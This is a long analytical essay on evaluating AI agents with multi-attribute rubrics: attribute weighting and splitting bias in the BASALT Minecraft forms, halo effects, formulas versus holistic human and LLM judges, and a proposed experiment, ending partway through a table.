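None of the three beats another on both cost and performance. Moving from low to high effort costs about $4.50 for each extra percentage point, and moving from high effort to GPT-5 costs about $9.15 per point. Of these three, low effort is best for anyone who values a point at less than $4.50, GPT-5 for anyone who values it at more than $9.15, and high effort for everyone in between. A buyer only needs to know which of these ranges their own valuation falls in.

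An option that no other dominates may still never be the best choice. If o4-mini had scored only 60% with high effort, neither of the other two options would dominate it, but one of them would always be better, however much a user would pay for an extra percentage point. A user could average about 62% for the same money by sending 57% of the tasks to GPT-5 and the rest to o4-mini with low effort. Kapoor and colleagues leave such options off their frontier.

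When there are more attributes, the evaluator can set a minimum weight *m* for each. If *dᵢ* is agent A's lead over agent B on attribute *i*, and there are *n* attributes whose weights add up to 1, the smallest possible weighted lead is

*m* Σ *dᵢ* + (1 − *nm*) × min *dᵢ*.

The least favourable weights for A give every attribute the minimum weight and put the rest on A's worst attribute. If A is ahead under these weights, it is ahead under every permitted set. With *m* = 0 this essentially tests for dominance, and with *m* = 1/*n* it compares equally weighted averages.

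For the four game-building agents, dominance ranks three of the six pairs. Both GPT agents dominate GLM-5.3, and Sol dominates Kimi K3. Astra fails to dominate Kimi K3 only because it is 0.4 points behind on function, and anyone who gives every score at least 1% of the weight will rank both GPT agents above the other two. With a minimum of 15%, the test ranks all six pairs, in the order Sol, Astra, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3. But Sol's lead over Astra and Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.3 can then be less than 0.2 points, too small to take seriously. The calculation also treats a point of human preference as equal to a point of function, although the agents' preference scores span 43 points and their function scores 14.

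Such conclusions hold only for readers whose concerns are all among the listed attributes. Kimi K3 dominates GLM-5.3 on the three automatic scores, so no weighting could put GLM-5.3 ahead. Yet players preferred GLM-5.3's games. Bai and colleagues note that the LLM judge is given short, silent clips, while people play a whole session. They don't report how many people voted, and the two agents won 30.6% and 27.4% of their actual comparisons, so the reversal could be due to chance. If it is real, players were responding to something that none of the automatic scores captured.

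## How much the result depends on which questions are asked

A fixed rule, a set of fitted weights and an attribute profile all start from a list of questions. If the list leaves out something important, or covers the same thing several times, the result can be wrong even when every answer is correct.

How much the choice of questions matters depends on how the evaluator uses the answers. Judges who give an overall verdict can still respond to features that nobody asked about. Fitted weights can correct for overlapping questions, because the model divides the weight among them, but they can't account for an attribute that isn't on the list. A fixed rule with equal weights counts overlapping questions more than once and also misses attributes that aren't on the list. A profile has no total to distort, but a reader may still be impressed by an agent that leads in most rows.

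### Counting the questions about a house

The BASALT form for the house task has seven comparative questions, and four of them concern the building's appearance or materials. The table shows each question's weight if an evaluator counts all seven equally, and if the evaluator first merges those four into a single attribute.

| Which player... | Seven equal questions | Appearance merged |
|---|---|---|
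| chose the better location | 14.3% | 25% |
| built the structure most like a house | 14.3% | 6.25% |
| was better at removing or avoiding unnecessary blocks | 14.3% | 25% |
| used more appropriate types of block | 14.3% | 6.25% |
| better matched the style of the village | 14.3% | 6.25% |
| built the better-looking house | 14.3% | 6.25% |
| seemed more human-like | 14.3% | 25% |

Suppose an evaluator asks seven equally weighted questions, four of them about appearance. Agent A wins those four and agent B wins the other three, so A wins overall by 4/7 − 3/7 = 0.14. If a second evaluator merges the four appearance questions into one, appearance drops from 57% of the total to 25%, and B wins by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The verdict changes even though the judges' answers haven't, and both evaluators can claim to have used equal weights.

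Nobody chose the 57% weight, though it might be about right, since the task is to build a house in the style of the village. The figure results from how many questions the organisers split appearance into, and they wrote the questions to help judges decide, not to set weights. Which questions count as being about appearance is also debatable. Stray blocks make a house look untidy, so an evaluator could include the question about unnecessary blocks as a fifth. Appearance would then get 71% of the weight before the merger and 33% after it.

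The form also lacks questions about efficiency and the final tour of the house. The waterfall and cave forms do cover efficiency, but leaving it out here may be deliberate, because a slow builder can still build a good house. Leaving out the tour is harder to defend, because the task description tells players to finish by showing the house from all sides. Skipping the tour doesn't lower an agent's score under any formula that uses only the answers on this form.

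### Why detail attracts weight

Splitting an attribute also affects the weights that people choose for themselves. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) split three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes and asked people to weight the attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less when the researchers worked out the weights from overall judgements. The researchers think that people notice an attribute more, and recall it more easily, when it is spelled out.

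If they are right, the BASALT form could influence even the overall verdicts. A judge who has just answered four questions about a building's appearance may give appearance more weight than they otherwise would.

Later experiments support the basic finding. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, list five studies of splitting, all of which found that the weights changed. But Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, objects that the early studies averaged the weights of many people and then drew conclusions about individuals. In her own data, a group gave one broad objective about half the weight on average. When people instead weighted its four parts alongside the other objective's two, the four parts received 64% in total, close to the 67% they would get if all six parts counted equally. Yet for one member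 of the group, splitting barely changed the weight, which was 77% for the whole objective and 79% for its parts. For some people, splitting an attribute even lowered its weight.

According to Pöyhönen, people often choose numbers that convey only the order of importance. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that weights calculated from ranks alone can easily change when someone rearranges the list of attributes. Suppose a person ranks location above appearance, and the method gives location 2 points and appearance 1. Appearance gets a third of the weight. If the evaluator splits appearance into style and materials, and the person ranks both below location, the points become 3, 2 and 1, and style and materials together get half the weight.

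*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, which uses weights from employees of an electric utility, proposes instead that people start from equal weights and don't adjust them enough. Someone who thinks appearance deserves 25% but sees the seven house questions would start at 57% and might stop halfway, at 41%. People do adjust, though. In 96 sets of weights from real environmental and energy decisions, Marttunen and colleagues found that the most important main objective got 43% on average and the least important 15%.

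Warning people seems to help only a little. Pöyhönen reports that people who knew more about the method showed less bias, but her groups were small. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with local residents and students in a real dispute about regulating a lake. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias appeared even among people told to avoid it, and some students treated the exercise as a calculation, so making their numbers match didn't necessarily give them a clearer opinion about the lake.

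### Attributes that depend on a condition

Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to score well on avoiding harm, but that score means little unless the agent also built a house. The only direct question on the house form is about harm, so the form has no direct question about whether the agent built a house.

Suppose an evaluator adds an eighth question, about harm, to the seven comparative questions and weights all eight equally. A random agent would then win the harm question, and with it an eighth of the total, against any opponent that damaged a fence while building a decent house. If neither agent built anything, most of the other answers might be draws, and harm alone could decide the winner.

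One solution is to replace the question with "Did the player build a house without harming the village?" The random agent would get no credit, but a "no" could mean that the player built nothing or that it wrecked a farm. It's better to ask about the house and the harm separately, and have the formula count harmlessness only if there is a house.

The waterfall form has an instruction to mark location as a draw when neither agent made a waterfall. The house form has no equivalent instruction, so a judge who sees two empty plots could reasonably choose Draw or N/A, or could pick the player who stood in the nicer spot.

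Even with a clear instruction, an average can mislead. Suppose an agent makes a waterfall in half its videos, while its opponents always make one. It loses on location whenever it builds nothing, and when it does build, it wins 80% of the time and loses 20%. Its average location score is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.2,

although it is good at choosing sites. An evaluator could instead report how often the agent builds, together with its location score of 0.6 in the videos where both agents built. The drawback is that this uses fewer comparisons, and the agent may have built only where the terrain was easy.

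An attribute can depend on another without duplicating it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives the example of code that compiles and code that passes its tests. Code must compile to pass, but the two criteria measure different things. The guide's test for duplication is to remove one criterion and see whether the rubric still evaluates the same things, with only the points changed. By this test, making a waterfall and siting it well are separate attributes. Block types and village style are less clearly separate, because a house made of the wrong material will rarely match its neighbours.

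### What studies of rubrics have found

*RubricRAG* (2026) measures these faults in rubrics written by language models. It compares a model's rubric with a human-written reference and calculates the share of reference criteria that the model missed, the share of the model's criteria that match nothing in the reference, and the share of pairs among the model's criteria that are too similar. The seven comparative questions on the house form make 21 pairs. If an evaluator considered the four appearance questions too similar, 6 of those pairs, or 29%, would be redundant.

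*RubricBench* (2026) finds large gaps between human and model criteria. The best method it tested, which started from broad criteria that people had chosen, recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria. A larger share of the models' criteria also had the lowest rating for necessity (17.9%, compared with 10.1% of the human ones). In one example, a user asked for code that would "handle all cases", which was impossible. The human criteria prioritized feasibility and honesty. The judge using the model's criteria marked down a correct refusal for "missing code" and preferred an answer with an invented solution.

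Omitted criteria affect verdicts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, reports an experiment on 1,147 difficult pairs in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved accuracy by 27% on average. But the human-written rubrics are not complete either, and two experts might disagree about what belongs in them.

The most direct evidence about agents comes from *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), in which the same language model wrote rubrics for the same programming tasks three times, with the same prompts. The three sets averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria per task, and the share of weight on each broad area differed by at most half a percentage point. But the particular criteria changed enough to alter scores and rankings.

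The researchers took four submissions per task and judged each one five times under each rubric. A submission's score had a standard deviation of 0.020 across repeated judgements with one rubric, and 0.081 across rubrics. The second figure compares averages of five judgements, which should vary by only about 0.009 if the judgements are independent, so the ratio of about four understates the difference. An evaluator can't fix this by running the judge again, and would have to try several rubrics. This is less of a concern for large comparisons, because the rubrics' overall ability to separate good submissions from bad ones was more stable than individual scores and rankings.

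The choice of criteria can also change which agent comes first. *RubricAtlas* (2026) uses criteria drawn from experts' reports to evaluate agents that research a question and write a long report. It divides the criteria into "consensus" and "differentiating" ones. Claude came first under all five weightings that used both kinds, and under the differentiating criteria alone. GLM came first under the consensus criteria alone. That ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.60 with the main ranking. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so if there were no ties, the two rankings ordered one pair of agents in five differently.

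*AgentPulse* (2026) ranks 50 agents on four factors, and changing the weight of one factor by 10 percentage points never moved an agent by more than one place. This doesn't show that the choice of questions matters little, because the test kept the same factors and changed their weights only modestly. By comparison, merging the appearance questions on the house form changes appearance's weight by 32 points.

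A few criteria can also account for much of a difference in scores, even if the same side would lead without them. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examined 24 essays by language models and six by students, which three readers had graded on 16 criteria. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100, and 8.19 of those points came from two criteria, spelling norms and a suitable register. Without these, the models would still have led by about 10 points. The students did best, or tied for best, on creativity and natural phrasing, where the readers agreed least. Because the study included only six student essays, it is more useful as an example of how to examine a total score than as a finding about students.

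### Repairing the list

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to group questions under broader attributes and weight the groups first. Marttunen and colleagues describe projects in which analysts hid the detailed attributes until people had weighted the broad ones. The BASALT organisers could agree on weights for location and appearance before writing any questions about either.

But grouping questions introduces its own bias. Marttunen and colleagues examined 103 sets of weights from real decisions and found that in 71% of them, attributes in the smallest group had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two groups had roughly equal total weights, regardless of how many attributes each contained. Merging the appearance questions has the same effect, because location then counts four times as much as matching the village's style. No arrangement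 is neutral, but the task description is a sensible guide. It mentions style, location, harm and a tour, so an evaluator who used these as groups would notice that no question covers the tour and that human-likeness doesn't fit any of the groups.

Another remedy is to delete redundant questions, which is easy only in extreme cases. *ARCO* (2026), a paper on rubrics for agents that work in several steps, shows one rubric with seven identical criteria and another with seven wordings of the same idea. For less obvious overlaps, *CriterAlign* (2026) has a language model reject a new criterion if the existing ones already cover at least 70% of its meaning. *Rubricon* (2026) ran several such checks. Deleting every criterion that any check flagged removed distinct criteria, while deleting only those that all the checks flagged left duplicates. Neither approach consistently improved the rubrics.

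*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) argues against merging similar criteria. It has a language model write criteria from several points of view, and a criterion that recurs across them may be important. This is a fair point when the criteria are written independently, but it doesn't apply to the house form, where the same organisers wrote all four appearance questions. Deleting questions also loses information that engineers could use. A judge in the published data praised a player for managing to build a house but complained about the type of blocks, which is more useful to a programmer than a low mark for style. An evaluator can keep similar questions and give them one shared weight.

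Researchers can look for missing attributes in the judges' written justifications, which average 37 words in the BASALT dataset. They could list the reasons that match no question on the form, such as standing idle, and add questions for the common ones. But the judges had already seen the questions, so they may have repeated the form's vocabulary or left out what they had already answered. Milani and colleagues suggest the second possibility for the animal pen task, whose form covers many details and whose justifications were the shortest in characters. A reason that rarely appears in the justifications may therefore still matter.

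Listing more candidate criteria helps only if the evaluator then picks the right ones. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) had language models draw up criteria from source documents, and found that much of what the short final rubrics lacked was already in the longer candidate list. It recommends choosing criteria that complement one another over those that repeat a point. The evidence comes from only four test tasks, all about mergers and acquisitions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

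The best way to check a list of questions is to test how well the answers predict overall verdicts from judges who never saw the list. No list will predict every verdict, since judges can give the same attribute answers and still choose different winners. If each judge sides with the more popular choice 90% of the time, two judges agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and even a perfect list could predict only 90% of individual verdicts. An evaluator whose list predicts 75% of these verdicts has reason to look for missing questions, but at 89%, better questions could add at most one percentage point.

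This check won't reveal double counting, because fitted weights can predict well even when many questions on the list are duplicates. It can also miss an attribute on which all the tested agents are alike. If none of them gives a tour of its house, a question about tours can't improve the predictions, and the list will look complete until someone tests an agent that does.

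## Whether separate questions give better judgements than one overall question

Even a complete list of questions is useful only if answering it leads to better judgements. Judges might give better answers when they consider one attribute at a time, and a formula might combine those answers better than the judges would. Either can be true without the other. Separate questions might make judges watch more carefully, even if their overall impression still picks the better agent more often than a formula does. Or judges might notice nothing new, but a formula might still help by keeping each attribute's weight the same across comparisons, so that judges don't prioritise the picture in one and the route in the next.

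Many experiments can't separate the effect of asking separate questions from the effect of combining the answers with a formula. If one group of judges gives a single overall rating, and researchers add up five separate ratings from another group, both the questions and the way of combining the answers differ. Researchers have to keep the formula the same and change how judges answer to test only the questions, and give the formula the same information as the judge to test only the formula.

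"Better" can mean more consistent or more accurate. Judgements are consistent if different judges agree, or if the same judge gives the same answer twice, and accurate if they match an outside standard, such as a known correct answer or a result measured later. Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong if the same irrelevant feature misleads them all.

### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He looked at army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities, such as physique, intelligence and leadership. The ratings were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. An officer who thought well of a man seemed to rate him highly on every quality.

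A correlation alone doesn't prove this, because good qualities may really go together. Nisbett and Wilson avoided this problem in *The Halo Effect* (1977) by showing students one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a foreign accent. He was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed between the films, but his face and accent were the same.

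The students generally didn't realise this had happened. Some who saw the cold version thought the teacher's appearance and accent had made them dislike him, when in fact disliking him had made them judge his appearance and accent more harshly. So asking judges whether their general impression affected their answers is a weak check.

A judge who loves a Minecraft agent's final photograph of a waterfall may remember its walk up the mountain as more efficient than it was. Asking about efficiency and the photograph separately doesn't prevent this, because the judge has usually watched both agents' videos before answering either question. Even if the organisers gave each question to a different judge, each judge would still see the whole performance. It would be safer to cut the videos so that whoever rates the movement never sees the waterfall.

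Bai and colleagues found that repainting a game lowered an LLM judge's rating of its controls. Among tests on AI agents' work, this is the closest to Nisbett and Wilson's experiment.

### Whether separate ratings make people agree more

The US National Institutes of Health once refused to have reviewers rate grant proposals criterion by criterion, on the grounds that nobody had compared this method with overall ratings on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) set out to make that comparison. People at scientific conventions rated each presentation either once overall or separately on each of five criteria.

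The separate ratings produced better agreement between raters in four of the six convention sessions, and three of those differences were statistically significant. The difference across all six sessions combined was also significant. In a second study, with posters instead of talks, separate ratings again produced better agreement, but the difference could have been due to chance.

This is evidence of consistency, from a test that made both changes at once. Five ratings together also contain less random error than one, so agreement could improve even if the separate questions didn't make anyone more careful.

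Some simple arithmetic shows how large that effect can be. Suppose 40% of the variation in a single rating reflects the quality of the talk, and the other 60% is the rater's own error. Two raters' scores then have a correlation of 0.40. If all five criteria track the same quality and the errors on them are unrelated, the raters' averages correlate at

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/5) = 0.77.

With a halo effect, the gain is much smaller. Suppose two thirds of the error is a general impression that the rater carries over to every criterion. That part doesn't average out, and the correlation only rises to

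0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2/5) = 0.48.

Averaging over several raters would remove more of the error if their impressions differ. If a charming speaker impresses all of them, they will agree more closely, and adding questions or raters will not reveal the mistake.

Arkes and colleagues also report that the separate ratings had a smaller variance in 35 of the 43 sessions in which they compared the two methods. Less random error would reduce the variance, but so would making the options look more alike, which Wilson and Schooler suspected happens when people rate many attributes. The difference matters in a competition because making agents look alike leads to more draws.

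### Formulas against experts

The best evidence about combining answers comes from hiring and university admissions, where researchers can check predictions against what people went on to do. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) gathered 25 samples from 17 studies. In each sample, a formula and human experts had both used information such as test scores, interviews and past records to predict the same outcome. The paper excluded comparisons in which the formula had information that the experts lacked.

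The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the outcomes:

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The correlation between predicted and actual job performance is more than 50% higher when a formula combines the information about applicants than when experts combine it in their heads. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an organisation hiring 30% of its applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system if it uses the experts' method.

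The near-tie in the last row depends heavily on one sample of 38 students, in which the correlation with the outcome was 0.74 for teachers' ratings and 0.54 for the formula. Without that sample, the experts' average correlation would be about 0.38 and the formula's would hardly change. But that would leave only two samples, so the row is better treated as uncertain than as a win for the formula.

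Many of the formulas used weights estimated by regression, so the researchers corrected for chance patterns in the samples. Under their strictest correction, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it didn't reverse. Equal weights need no such correction. Eight of the 25 samples used them, and the formula did better than the experts in all eight. (Some of these samples seem to include the same people, so they aren't eight independent tests.)

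The researchers attribute the result to how experts weigh evidence. An expert may give more weight to past achievements for one applicant and to the interview for the next. Earlier research found that such adjustments rarely improve predictions, though they would be sensible if the expert could tell when each kind of evidence matters more. A formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements usually predicts outcomes better than the expert does, because it applies the same priorities every time. Weights fitted to BASALT verdicts might similarly apply the judges' priorities more consistently than the judges do.

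The meta-analysis also weakens the argument that overall verdicts are trustworthy because a judge can take everything into account, since extra information helps only if the judge uses it properly. In many of the studies, the experts had more information about the applicants than the formula used, and they still predicted less well.

Researchers can't check verdicts on waterfalls against a later outcome like job performance, but they can check them against the majority verdict of other judges. An evaluator could have ten people judge each pair, apply a formula to one person's attribute answers, and test whether the result predicts the other nine people's majority verdict better than that person's own overall verdict does. If it does, the formula is removing noise; otherwise, the overall verdict contains something the answers miss.

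Evaluators who dislike formulas could instead delay the overall verdict. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony proposed this for business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). A company considering an acquisition, for example, would list the important attributes in advance, assess each as independently as possible, and discuss the overall decision only once all the assessments were ready. People would then decide by judgement, with the assessments in front of them. The article doesn't test the procedure, so it doesn't provide an effect size.

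The BASALT form follows the same order, but one person answers every question, so the assessments aren't independent. In a closer imitation, several people would each assess one attribute, and another person would see their answers, watch the videos and then decide.

### Asking LLM judges one question at a time

An evaluator can easily separate the questions for an LLM judge by sending each one in a new request. The model then can't see its earlier answers, although it still reads the whole piece of work each time.

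*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested fairly directly whether separate questions give better judgements. Two LLM judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics, either with one request per criterion or with all the criteria in a single request. The scoring formula was the same in both cases.

Judges were less accurate in seven of eight settings when they assessed all the criteria together. Their verdicts on repeated assessments of the same answer were also less consistent in seven of the eight. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient, passing more of the criteria that an answer met but also more that it didn't meet. This shift was larger for criteria near the beginning and middle of the list than near the end. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

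This leniency isn't clear evidence of a halo effect. A halo effect should make the judge stricter on the details of answers it rates poorly overall, as well as more lenient on those it rates well, but the smaller judge mostly answered yes more often. The dependence on position also suggests that the model handled a long list badly.

"Accurate" here means agreeing with the majority of three stronger language models, since there were no human labels. That's a weak standard if models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that they do. In that study, several models judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from benchmarks that people had already labelled. Three were ordinary LLM judges, and another, Jev, is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

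On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, these four judges agreed with one another more than with people. For essays by language learners, the judges' average agreement was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Among the errors about which Jev was most confident, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

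The human labels aren't perfect either. Almost half of the essay labels fell exactly halfway between two levels before the researchers rounded them up, which makes a slightly stricter judge look wrong more often. Even so, agreement from a second LLM judge, or among a panel of three, adds less evidence than it seems to.

Rao and Callison-Burch also ran the LLM judges with one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once, mainly to check their comparison with decision models, which always read the whole rubric. The decision model Jev was significantly less accurate than LLM judges given one criterion at a time in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and significantly more accurate in another 4. Reading all the criteria together is therefore not always a serious handicap. But this compares different models, so it is weaker evidence about separate questions than Zhang and colleagues' experiment,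 which tested the same model both ways.

### When better judgements don't train better models

Developers also use LLM judges to train other models, where it matters whether the scores are useful for training as well as correct. Zhang and colleagues trained two small models using the judges' scores. Each model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training reinforced the ones that scored better than the rest. A stronger model then graded the results.

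Judging the criteria separately led to a higher final score in 10 of 16 comparisons. The average gain was only about 0.8 points out of 100, and many of the individual differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. An evaluator who has to pay for one request per criterion might reasonably decide the gain isn't worth the cost.

The researchers also replaced yes-or-no answers with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, this made the judgements less accurate in all four settings, but the models trained with ratings were better in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties than yes-or-no answers, and the model learns nothing from a question if all eight answers to it get the same score.

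For training, a slightly wrong rating that puts eight answers in roughly the right order can be more useful than correct yes-or-no answers that leave them tied. Accuracy still matters, because random differences in the ratings of equally good agents would be a drawback when deciding who wins a prize.

A third test varied whether the judge explained itself before or after each verdict. Models trained by a judge that gave its verdict before explaining it ranked first or tied for first in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was clearest with the smaller judge, and the researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a poor explanation and then stick to it. That resembles Wilson and Schooler's explanation of why analysing reasons can lead to worse choices. The resemblance is limited, though, because a language model generates its verdict from text that includes its explanation, and a better model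 might be enough to fix the problem.

### Whether LLM judges need a formula

He and colleagues used 620 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in which one response is known to be better. In one method, the judge gave each response a direct overall score. In another, it scored separate criteria, which the program combined using the analytic hierarchy process. The researchers also combined the two scores. The table shows how often the direct score and the combined score picked the right response:

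| LLM judge | Direct, scale of 1–10 | Combined, scale of 1–10 | Direct, scale of 1–5 | Combined, scale of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.83% | 76.95% | 71.77% | 78.06% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.81% | 82.10% | 75.00% | 78.87% |
| qwen3.5-9b | 82.70% | 84.07% | 81.91% | 84.66% |
| qwen3.5-35b | 87.38% | 87.19% | 85.73% | 86.95% |

The combined score helped the two weakest judges by 4 to 7 points, but made little difference to the strongest. The separate criteria alone were sometimes worse than a direct score. With the ordinary version of the method, they gave 81.44% for qwen3.5-9b on the longer scale and 83.60% for qwen3.5-35b on the shorter one. Someone with a strong judge would therefore lose accuracy by replacing the overall score with the formula, but might gain a little by keeping both.

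It's hard to say why the combined score helps. The separate questions might give the judge a more complete view, or the formula might weigh the answers better. Combining two scores also reduces random error and breaks ties when the judge gives both responses the same direct score. A fairer comparison would be against the average of several direct scores from the same judge, which would have some of the same advantages without any separate criteria.

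How the program combines the scores is also questionable. It gives the criteria-based score a weight of e^(−7*c*), where *c* is the consistency ratio, and gives the rest to the direct score, although the paper elsewhere describes a simple average. At *c* = 0.1, the two scores get about equal weight. If the judge's statements about importance are perfectly consistent, the direct score gets no weight, even if those statements are wrong.

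Cao and colleagues' results also suggest that strong judges don't need a formula on JudgeBench, where Kimi-K3's overall verdicts were much more accurate than a weighted sum of its attribute answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports a similar result in training. They either had the judge check each criterion and added up the points, or gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score. Training with the overall score produced the better model. As with Arkes's presentations, though, the two methods differed both in the questions asked and in how the answers were combined.

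These results seem to conflict with the research on hiring, where even equally weighted scores beat experts' judgements. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the conflict. Many qualities each contribute a little to job performance, so adding them up works well. In JudgeBench, one response is usually better because its answer is correct, and a sum that also gives credit for clarity or detail can hide that. The Minecraft tasks combine both cases, since scores for location and view can reasonably be added up, but a finished waterfall is a requirement.

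A formula mostly helps by removing inconsistency, so it helps less when the judge already weighs the evidence reliably. Most people who judge Minecraft videos for a few dollars probably don't weigh it that reliably. But Cao and colleagues' fitted weights improved LLM judges' average agreement with reference labels, so whether a formula gives better verdicts than a judge depends partly on where its weights come from.

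The results for people and language models agree better about the effect of separate questions. Separate questions made people's ratings of talks more consistent with one another, and made each LLM judge's verdicts on text more repeatable. But these are different tasks, and none of the studies compared separate questions with a single overall question for judging what an agent did.

### An experiment for BASALT

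The published BASALT verdicts can't fill this gap, because every judge saw the attribute questions first. The waterfall form asks about efficiency and human-likeness, although the task description mentions neither. If those questions led judges to care more about how the players moved, weights fitted to the verdicts would also look more successful, because the form would have helped create the pattern the weights describe.

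The organisers could measure this by randomly giving judges one of three forms:

- Overall only: the judge picks the better player and answers nothing else.
- Attributes first: the judge answers the attribute questions and then picks the better player, as in 2022.
- Overall first: the judge picks the better player and then answers the attribute questions.

The website would show one question at a time and lock each answer, so judges couldn't read ahead or go back. The written justification would come last on every form. Each judge would use the same form throughout, because someone who has seen the attribute questions will remember them during the next pair of videos. For the same reason, the overall-first form can't replace the overall-only one.

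Comparing the verdicts on the overall-only and attributes-first forms would show whether the attribute questions change the verdict. Comparing the attribute answers on the other two forms would show whether judges adjust those answers after picking a winner. If they do, the answers on location and picture should match the overall verdict more often when the verdict comes first.

The best pairs to use have one agent that moves better and another that makes the better waterfall. If the attribute questions draw attention to movement, judges who answer them first should prefer the better mover more often. To detect an increase in that preference from 50% to 60% with the usual statistical standards, the organisers would need about 385 verdicts per form, not counting draws. At the 2022 rate of draws for waterfalls, they would need about 1,670 comparisons across the three forms. At $3.75 each, these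 would cost about $6,300, less than half of the $14,849 that Milani and colleagues report spending on the 2022 evaluation.

Detecting an increase of 5 points would take roughly four times as many comparisons. Verdicts from the same person also resemble each other, so the organisers would need many judges rather than a few who each make many comparisons.

A difference in results between the forms wouldn't show which one is better. For the animal pen, the organisers could check many of the facts themselves and count the judges' mistakes. For the waterfall, they could see which form produces more agreement, but that measures only consistency. They could also use the majority verdict of a large group of experienced players as the standard, but it would favour whichever form those players had used.

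A test for the halo effect would avoid this problem. The organisers could take one waterfall video and make a second version, changing only the final picture so that it is badly aimed. Half of the judges would see each version, against the same opponent. If judges rate the player's movement as less efficient in the version with the bad picture, the picture has affected an answer that should not depend on it. The organisers could then repeat the test with judges who answer only the efficiency question, to see whether asking it on its own reduces the effect.

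## Whether judges reward the attributes that are easiest to see

A judge can quickly tell which waterfall makes the better picture, but checking a fence for gaps takes work. If verdicts depend mostly on what is easy to see, an agent with an attractive result can beat one whose work is sound.

Suppose an agent builds an animal pen with a gap in the fence, and a judge rates it too highly. The judge may lack the evidence because the camera never shows that side of the pen. Or the judge may see a neat fence and assume it is closed, inferring a hidden attribute from a visible one. Or the judge may notice the gap but give it too little weight because the pen looks good.

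Giving a secure fence more weight in the formula helps only with judges who noticed the gap and didn't mind it. Judges who missed the gap have already answered that the animals can't escape, so the extra weight makes the result worse.

### Why the BASALT organisers accepted the risk

In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues warned that judges might ignore factors the organisers cared about, or "overweight features that aren't actually very important". They didn't consider this a major problem for a competition, because contestants should be trying to satisfy the judges, whatever the organisers think. They added that in real applications it would also matter whether the verdicts reflect real-world value.

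That is fair to the teams, since they all face the same judges, but a high rank shows only that an agent pleased those judges. The same proposal suggests training recommender systems to promote content that people predict will improve users' well-being. The problem the organisers set aside would matter a great deal for such systems, because a person can see immediately whether a video is funny, but its effect on well-being may take months to appear.

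The judge who favored an agent that could move around over one that couldn't climb a mountain also relied on a visible attribute. The choice was reasonable because neither agent had finished and there was no waterfall to compare. Milani and colleagues picked that comment at random, and one comment can't show how often this happens. But if judges settle many comparisons between weak agents this way, those agents' ratings will mostly measure how well they move around.

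Judges may also have missed things that were in the videos. They spent an average of 375 seconds on each house comparison, including filling in the form and writing the justification. Human players took an average of 391 seconds to build one house, so two videos of that length would last about 13 minutes. Unless the agents' videos were much shorter, many judges must have skipped or sped through parts of them. A judge who skipped to the end would see the finished house but could miss damage the agent did earlier, such as trampling a farm.

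### Attributes that mean little on their own

Judges who know an agent's exact score on an attribute can still ignore it if they don't know what counts as a good score. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, while others saw only one.

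In another of his studies, 112 students set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had written 70 programs in the language that the job required and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. The table gives the average prices from the website Read the Sequences and the average salaries from Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*:

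| Option | Judged together | Judged alone |
|---|---|---|
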